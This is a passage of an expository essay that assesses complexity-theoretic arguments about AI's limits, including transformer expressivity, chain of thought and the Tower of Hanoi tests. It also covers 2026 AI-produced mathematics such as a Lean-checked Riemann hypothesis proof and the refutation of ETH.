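Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 1. D is the distribution of human behaviour when AI-by-Learning is introduced, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on the artificial pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the reduction would not work. The proof does show that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, but theorists have long known that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

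Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on what the behaviours are, so we could replace them with the correct labels for photographs in the ImageNet collection. The argument would then "prove" that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

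van Rooij and colleagues have an answer to the success of existing systems, which is that their performance cannot scale up. Their theorem concerns how the cost grows as situations become more complex, so it is compatible with good results on simple ones. This is a fair reading of any result about growth. But it also leaves room for a machine that handles every situation a person could face, because people can take in only a limited amount of information. The theorem doesn't give a size at which learning becomes impractical.

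A stronger defence is that human behaviour is nearly as varied as the proof requires. According to the paper, human intelligence is general because people can use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems. If people can follow any algorithm, some of their behaviour is as hard to learn as the output of any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow any algorithm in their heads, because working memory is small. With pen and paper they can do more, but a record of their working may make the behaviour easier to learn. If the data leave out the working, some cases become unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key. But another person couldn't predict those either, so they don't show that machines must fall short of people.

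A weaker defence is that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample. This condition follows from the assumption that the mind is a computer, but it excludes very little. It still allows, for example, data from cryptographic functions designed to look random.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about proteins and has a similar weakness. Evolution's success is evidence that minds can arise with feasible resources, but evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible,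 and his objection leaves that question as open as it was before the 2024 paper.

### An argument from the cost of one step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) tried to derive a limit on what such a model can do from the amount of computation this takes. If the input has N tokens, each represented by d numbers, the transformer does about N²·d operations, mainly because it compares every token with every other. The content of the input doesn't change the count, so a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens.

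Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more computation than this. They extend the conclusion to agents (programs that use a language model to take actions) and say that one agent cannot check another's work on such tasks. In their proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time.

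The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not whether a given task is one of them, and several of the paper's examples are not. One is to count the strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n. The paper treats this as exponential because there are nᵏ strings, but a model only has to calculate nᵏ. Another is to multiply two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the simplest method. If n is 100, the prompt must contain at least 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million, while n³ is one million. The model therefore has enough operations for the task, though it may not use them correctly.

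The bigger problem is that the N²·d figure covers one pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. An agent can also write a program and run it on an ordinary computer, where the running time doesn't depend on the size of the prompt. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can. But they doubt that the long written reasoning of newer models helps, because each step has the same limited complexity and the number of steps is too small for many tasks. Having too few steps can be a real constraint, but the limited complexity of each step is not an obstacle in principle, since ordinary computers also build long calculations from very simple steps.

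Their claim about checking rests on the travelling salesman problem. They say an agent would have to compare a 20-city tour with about 10¹⁷ others to confirm that it is the shortest, because they don't allow the checker to use bounds or shortcuts. A standard method from the 1960s finds the shortest tour in roughly n²·2ⁿ steps, or about 400 million for 20 cities. Llama used about 260 times as many operations on its 17-token prompt. A proof can also be much quicker to check than to find, as with the 85,900-city tour.

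The argument is still partly right, because an agent reviewing another agent's claim to have found the best schedule or route may have no quick way to confirm it. Checking that a route through a set of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres only requires adding up the distances, but checking that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the shortest one.

### What transformers cannot do in one pass

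Better theorems describe what a transformer can do if it must answer immediately. In each layer of a transformer, attention updates every token with weighted averages of information from other tokens. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, or applying one lookup to the result of another. For example, a prompt might state that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, and then ask for the birthday of Frédéric's father.

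Suppose the prompt lists n people's fathers and n people's birthdays. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot always answer correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, which collect information separately, d is the number of values each head collects, and p is the number of bits in each value. The right side is the number of bits needed to describe an arbitrary list of n entries in full. The left side is how much information about that list can reach the position where the answer must appear. In a single layer, that information has to be sent before the layer has worked out which entry it needs, so if there is too little room for the whole list, the needed entry may be missing.

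With 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, the left side is 66,048, and the limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and random facts, the layer must get at least 17% of the answers wrong. But language models have dozens of layers, and a second layer can look up the birthday after the first has found the father.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to more layers. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot perform a certain chain of L lookups in a prompt of n tokens if

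Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

This was the first limit on multi-layer transformers that did not depend on an unproven conjecture. One more layer makes the same task easy. The bound is extremely weak in practice, because with two layers and the same numbers as before, it applies only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³, tokens. Real transformers may fail on much shorter prompts, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

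Peng and colleagues point out that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can be simulated with very little memory, about log N bits for a prompt of N tokens. If standard conjectures about memory are right, such a transformer cannot solve large cases of several problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, including the version of SAT in which no clause has more than two variables. They call such results "mere warnings" because the results don't show how large a case must be before the transformer fails.

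Journalists and researchers linked these theorems to failures in real models. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described the results as evidence of a hard limit. In the article, Nouha Dziri recounts her team's tests from early 2023. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. It never solved a well-known logic puzzle about five houses. The article suggested that having models write out their reasoning steps was a short-term fix.

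### How written steps extend a transformer

In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer and reads them back as input, which lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers carry out a calculation of any length. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence without these steps, but writing T steps lets it do T operations in sequence. A transformer with only one layer can complete the chain of lookups that Chen and colleagues studied if it writes down each result.

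Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the steps add. They compared transformers with Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps on an input of length n, and CoT(t) is the class that transformers can solve with about t written steps. A transformer can simulate the machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the machine's state and what it wrote on the tape. To look up the symbol at a position, the transformer uses attention to find the token that last changed that position. The table shows what different numbers of steps allow.

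| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| About log n | little more; still only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading |
| Any polynomial in n | exactly P |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that with no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

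A version of the time hierarchy theorem holds for chain of thought. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that if the number of written steps r is at least the input length n, increasing it to r^(1+ε) makes more problems solvable for any ε > 0. Their proof uses the classical theorem that Sikka and Sikka cite. With any fixed limit on steps, there are problems a transformer cannot solve, as is true of every computer, but some of them can be solved if the limit is raised.

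These results concern what a transformer could do with the right weights. They assume somewhat idealised attention and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text, and they don't show that training will find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation in practice.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the difference between a hard problem and a long one. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. The number of moves is therefore

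M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. At a billion moves a second, 64 disks would take 585 years. But a simple rule gives every move, so no search is needed. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going around the three pegs in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

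In June 2025 Apple researchers used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that the models did well with a few disks but failed completely as the number increased. Near the point of failure the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were allowed to write more. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Sikka and Sikka cite this failure to support their limit.

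A small, constant error rate could produce a collapse like this without any limit on the complexity a model can handle, because the test counted a solution with one wrong move as a failure. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. It would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% of the time with 10 and less than 2% of the time with 12. A constant error rate can't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, however.

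Critics also objected to the scoring. The full list of moves for larger towers was longer than the models were allowed to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same paper had no solution, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. When one critic instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, defended Apple's conclusion in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He accepts that the answer for 12 disks was too long for some models, and that the Apple team should have dealt with this, but he argues that output length does not explain the results as a whole. He is right, since models were already failing on towers whose solutions would have fitted. He concludes more broadly that nobody can trust language models to carry out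 an algorithm as problems get longer and less like their training data.

In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used a small, inexpensive language model that did not write long chains of thought. The system asked for one move at a time and showed the model only the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow. It repeated each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long.

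If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of getting s moves right in a row is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each step is correct with probability 0.998 and there is no voting, the chance of completing a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi is about 10⁻⁹¹². If an answer must lead by three votes before it is accepted at each step, the chance is about 99%. The number of votes needed grows only slowly as the task gets longer, so voting can make a long calculation reliable even when single attempts at a step sometimes fail.

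This shows that language models can carry out such long procedures, but it only partly answers Marcus. The researchers supplied the rule and divided the task into single moves, and they did not test whether a model could do either itself. Voting also fails if a model makes the same mistake most of the time.

By late 2026, agents were doing much of this planning themselves. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, over many steps of writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again. They have also produced mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They are weaker where no quick check exists, as when the coding agents tried to predict protein structures.

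## Does the difficulty of finding proofs limit AI in mathematics?

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Progress was slow, and in 1973 Lighthill blamed this on combinatorial explosion. The following year the logician Michael Rabin supported this view with theorems about how long proofs can be. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, updated the argument and concluded that AI would not make open mathematical questions substantially easier to settle.

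Two years later, AI systems had settled hundreds of open questions, and a mathematician working with one had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question. The theorems behind the argument still hold, but they are poor predictors of how hard it is to answer the questions mathematicians choose to ask.

### The argument from proof search

Dean and Naibo treat finding proofs as a decision problem: given a statement and a fixed set of axioms, decide whether the statement follows from the axioms. Their argument has three premises:

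1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of this decision problem is an accurate measure of how difficult it is.
2. For a wide range of axioms, the decision problem is extremely complex.
3. If a problem is that complex, no computer that people can build and use will be able to solve arbitrary cases of it.

The second premise rests on established theorems. The table shows how the difficulty depends on what the statements can express.

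| Subject of the statements | Difficulty of deciding what is provable |
|---|---|
| True-or-false variables | as hard as showing that a SAT formula has no solution |
| Euclidean geometry | at least exponential time in the worst case |
| Whole numbers, with addition only | at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n |
| Whole numbers, with addition and multiplication | undecidable |

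Rabin and Michael Fischer proved the bound for addition, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸.

Provability is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly tell whether every given statement has a proof, however long it runs. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does, and if it never stops, sound axioms cannot prove that it stops. A program that could always decide what is provable could therefore decide which programs stop. A computer can still search through every possible proof in order of length, and it will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it will search forever.

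All these results concern arbitrary statements, but mathematicians work on particular ones. Dean and Naibo took this objection seriously, noting that testing whether a number is prime has long been easier for numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 than for numbers in general. Open questions that arise naturally might likewise be easier than arbitrary statements, or they might be harder. Dean and Naibo knew of no systematic attempt to find out.

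### The claim that computers succeed only by brute force

Computers had already settled some open questions by 2024, and Dean and Naibo examined three of them. They argued that each result has "low logical complexity", meaning that it has the form "there is an n with property P", where a program can check P for any given n. One finite example is enough to prove such a statement, so a program can generate candidates and test them until one works. Dean and Naibo count this as brute force even if the program chooses its candidates cleverly.

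Their oldest example is the Robbins problem from the 1930s, which asks whether three short axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A mathematician showed that the answer is yes if the axioms imply that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". William McCune's program EQP found such a pair. The successful run took eight days, and the proof was only 13 lines long.

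In 2016 a SAT solver settled whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can always be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It found such a colouring for n = 7,824 and produced a 200-terabyte proof that none exists for n = 7,825.

The third example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, used a language model to look for large sets of points with no three in a line, on an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. The model wrote short programs to build such sets, and the system scored the programs and returned the best to the model to improve. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

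Most famous open questions have a more complex form. People had usually settled such questions by borrowing concepts from distant fields or inventing new theories, and Dean and Naibo saw no sign of computers doing this. They expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". They accepted that a computer might one day settle a famous problem by something like brute force, but thought this "may still be a long way off".

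### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI, on subjects from number theory to complexity theory itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch discussed several of them in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026). The one that impressed him most was Paul Erdős and Pál Turán's conjecture that a set of positive whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length if the reciprocals of its members add up to infinity. Mathematicians had proved this only for sequences of three numbers, and Gasarch thought people might prove it for four but not for more. OpenAI's model proved it for every length. No finite example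 could have proved the conjecture, because it covers infinitely many infinite sets.

The clearest case of a model succeeding without brute force is a result about colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that this takes at least four colours and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that at least five are needed by constructing a network of 1,581 points, with links between points one unit apart, for which four colours are not enough. Jaan Parts later reduced the network to 509 points.

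OpenAI's model proved that five colours are not enough either. Gasarch first assumed that it had searched cleverly for a larger network, but the proof works differently:

1. If a five-colouring of the plane exists, then so does one that is "measurable" in a weak sense. Roughly, a colouring is measurable if each colour covers a region with a well-defined area.
2. No five-colouring of that kind exists.

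Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but Gasarch considers it new to use weakly measurable ones to prove something about all colourings.

The result also gives reason to doubt that a statement's form predicts how it will be proved. A theorem that Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős published in 1951 implies that if five colours are not enough for the plane, they are not enough for some finite network of points. One finite example could therefore have settled the question, and Dean and Naibo expected computers to prove statements of this kind by search. The model instead used a general argument that did not require finding the network.

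### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part ½, apart from a well-understood "trivial" family. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, implies the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

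There are infinitely many of these zeros, so no finite list of them can prove the hypothesis, although one zero off the line would disprove it. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias gave an equivalent statement that uses only ordinary numbers. The hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number n ≥ 1 satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and Hₙ = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A computer could confirm this for one number after another forever without proving the hypothesis.

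OpenAI's October release included a major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao then predicted that a team of humans and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, starting from an analogy with a solved problem, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

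*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes and their powers. Over arbitrarily late ranges of x, the sums never exceed

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

where ε can be as small as we like. A zero with real part β greater than ½ would contribute a term that grows like x^β. The proof shows that this is incompatible with the bound, so there are no zeros to the right of the line. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either.

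This argument deals with all the zeros at once rather than searching for an example. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the bound seems to draw on "the full power of modern developments" in two large areas of number theory. Dean and Naibo had associated drawing on deep theory in this way with human mathematicians.

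### What the computer checks establish

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. An AI-written version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written checking programs had accepted it. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, which matters because Lean itself had a bug earlier in the year that allowed this. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). One program checked all 1,484,729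 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

A checker confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, which may differ from the one claimed in a paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement came from Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

OpenAI's release was less thorough. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of its papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Buzzard added, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves only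 a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. The mismatches are a reason to check each result separately, but they do not affect results whose Lean statements match those in the papers.

### How each side can read the year

A defender of Dean and Naibo can still call all of this brute force. Dean and Naibo conceded in their paper that "this statement has a proof" is itself a claim that one finite example, the proof, can establish. Claude wrote candidate steps and Lean tested them, which fits the pattern of generating and testing. But a human mathematician who tries ideas and checks them fits it too, so on this reading the claim no longer separates machines from people.

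It also leaves the success unexplained. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. If each line offered only two options, there would be about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ possible texts of that length, so Claude must have had very good guidance about what to try. Dean and Naibo had noticed a smaller version of the same puzzle in FunSearch and the SAT solver, which also succeeded after examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

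Some results from 2026 fit their account better. Over the summer, Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, by finding a counterexample, a finite object that anyone can check. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Tao explains that their strategy is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. A defender of the account can add that an expert steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but this is a weak reply to OpenAI's results, most of which took one prompt. A better reply is that we can't tell from a list of solved problems how many others the models tried and failed to solve.

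A separate complaint is that the Riemann proof is hard to read. Many mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and in late November nobody could yet read this one that way. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that the "readable" edition of the code still had about 480,000 lines after more than 2,000 further edits. Gasarch found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read too. But Dean and Naibo's prediction was about finding proofs, and they accepted the 200-terabyte colouring proof as a genuine discovery, so rejecting the Riemann proof because it is unreadable would change the standard after the event.

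Critics can fault the first premise, because the difficulty of deciding arbitrary statements turned out to be a bad measure of the difficulty of the questions mathematicians care about. Gödel and Turing proved their theorems in the 1930s, and people kept settling open questions for decades afterwards. So the theorems did not imply that any particular question was out of reach, or that such questions would be as hard for machines as for people.

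### What the theorems still rule out

No program can settle every mathematical question. When a model fails to prove a conjecture, there is no general way to tell whether a proof exists. Some short theorems may have only proofs too long for any computer to write down. If a widely believed conjecture about NP is correct, some true-or-false formulas must be theorems of this kind. AI has also extended the list of undecidable problems, with one of OpenAI's papers proving that no program can always determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions.

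Mathematicians can also always ask more questions. This means mathematics can never be finished, but it doesn't limit how quickly machines can answer the questions people ask.

A lack of new ideas might limit AI in practice. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) imagines that within ten years AI will have proved everything that known techniques can prove. Further progress would then need new ideas, and he doubts that current language models can produce them. The plane-colouring proof makes it hard to separate known techniques from new ideas because, by Gasarch's own account, it used a known concept in a new way.

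## Are the assumptions behind hardness arguments themselves secure?

Most claims that a problem is hard depend on a conjecture. For example, a proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out a fast general method only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Theorists added stronger conjectures to state more precisely how hard problems are. In autumn 2026, AI systems refuted some of these conjectures and proved others.

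Neither the refutations nor the proofs have changed much in practice. The refutations produced algorithms that save a negligible amount of time, or save time only on impossibly large inputs. The proofs concern exact answers and worst-case guarantees, which learned approximations don't offer.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, but faster methods exist. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on such progress, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under the ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

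Theorists have derived hundreds of lower bounds from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). For example, finding k mutual friends among n people by trying every group takes about nᵏ steps, and *Computational Complexity* explains that no method could do substantially better if ETH is true.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced algorithms that refute the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm ten days earlier without human input. Both algorithms take at most

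2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant and the logarithms are to base 2. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Even if C were 1, a formula with a million variables would take 2^(0.97n) steps, more than the 1985 method needs, and the real constants are much larger.

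Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why the algorithm is slow. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares some bits. It must then sum a product of table entries over all settings of those bits. To do this, it rewrites the sum as a combination of easier sums, merges groups of nodes, and repeats. Each round multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 (1/√2) but also squares the number of nodes. Halving the exponent therefore takes K⁴ nodes, and cutting it to a tenth takes K¹⁰⁰.

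Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Majdoddin's calculation agrees for formulas with as many clauses as variables, putting the crossover at 2³³⁸⁵⁸, or about 10¹⁰¹⁹². For 3-SAT formulas in general, he estimates 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. His own improvements lower the crossover for formulas with as many clauses as variables to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can help with general formulas below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm has an even larger crossover point than Anthropic's.

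A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary refutation of only 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively.

Engineers who use SAT solvers gain nothing from the refutation, because no computer could store a formula with 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

The effect on theory is also smaller than it first seemed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) disputes a *WIRED* headline's claim that decades of research are irrelevant. The paper returns to the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm can solve SAT on all formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms don't violate this, since they divide the exponent by something that grows more slowly than any power of n. Most of the old lower bounds survive with slightly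 smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes about 2^(√n) steps, and the older hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(n^0.49).

Even the theoretical speed-up doesn't extend to many NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected piece of a network. A natural translation uses about n log n variables, and the extra log n factor outweighs what the new algorithms save. The travelling salesman problem has the same difficulty.

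### Why people had believed the refuted conjectures

Anthropic also refuted two conjectures about problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and theorists believed that it takes about n² steps. The new algorithm takes n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1%, even if the new method has no extra overhead. For the other problem, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

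In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed these conjectures. He thought P and NP differ mainly because many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT and, more persuasively to him, because such an algorithm would also give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. For ETH, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), he had only the failed attempts and his own opinion.

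Failed attempts to find faster algorithms were poor evidence for the exact conjectures, but better evidence that nobody would soon find a much faster one, since the algorithms that refuted all three conjectures were only slightly faster than the conjectures allowed. Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM conjecture with a lower bound of n^1.5, "at least until AI" beats that too.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

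The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns approximate answers. In a unique game, a player gives each node of a network a label from a fixed list. Each link has a rule that pairs every label at one end with exactly one label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one node's label determines the labels of all the nodes connected to it. If even 1% of the rules must be broken, this method fails, because the player doesn't know which rules to ignore.

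OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) states that, for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, a polynomial-time translation exists from 3-SAT formulas to unique games. If the formula has a solution, some labelling of the game satisfies at least 1 − ε of its rules. If the formula has none, no labelling satisfies more than δ of them. With ε and δ both at 0.01, any method that could tell a 99% satisfiable game from a 1% satisfiable one could also solve 3-SAT.

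The maximum cut problem shows why this matters for approximation. The task is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but in the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that gets close:

1. Give each node an arrow of length 1 instead of a group. A computer chooses the directions to maximise the sum, over all links, of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at the two ends. This is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve efficiently.
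2. Cut through the centre of the arrows with a random plane, and put the nodes on each side in one group. This separates the ends of a link with probability θ/π.

Every real division corresponds to arrows that point in two opposite directions, so the sum in the first step is at least as large as the best cut. The probability θ/π is never less than 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2. The ratio is lowest at about 134°, where the two quantities are 0.742 and 0.845. The method therefore achieves, on average, at least 87.8% of the best cut.

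Khot and others had proved that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture also makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a long list of other optimisation problems. OpenAI also proved the result for maximum cut without using the conjecture. On 1 December, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* that, when the goal is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible and clauses have up to nine variables, no fast algorithm can guarantee 87.34% of the maximum. Because the conjecture has been proved, this result assumes only that P and NP are different.

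Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a cut of more than about 878 links on every network whose best cut has 1,000. The theorem doesn't rule out a heuristic or a trained model finding 990 or all 1,000 on the networks people need to divide.

The date of the proof surprised even people who expected one. In 2006 Gasarch thought the conjecture would be proved by 2011, and in January 2026 he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

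### VP and VNP

The formula for the permanent of a table of numbers is almost the same as the formula for its determinant. For the two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both add up n! products, but in the determinant half of them have minus signs. Those signs allow terms to cancel, so a computer can find the determinant in about n³ steps. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job.

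In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method computes the permanent. His version of P versus NP counts only additions and multiplications. VP is the class of polynomials that a reasonably small number of these operations can compute. VNP, which includes the permanent, also allows sums of such polynomials over exponentially many strings of 0s and 1s. Until November 2026 theorists were far from a proof. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), the best general lower bound for a specific polynomial with t variables was only about t log t operations.

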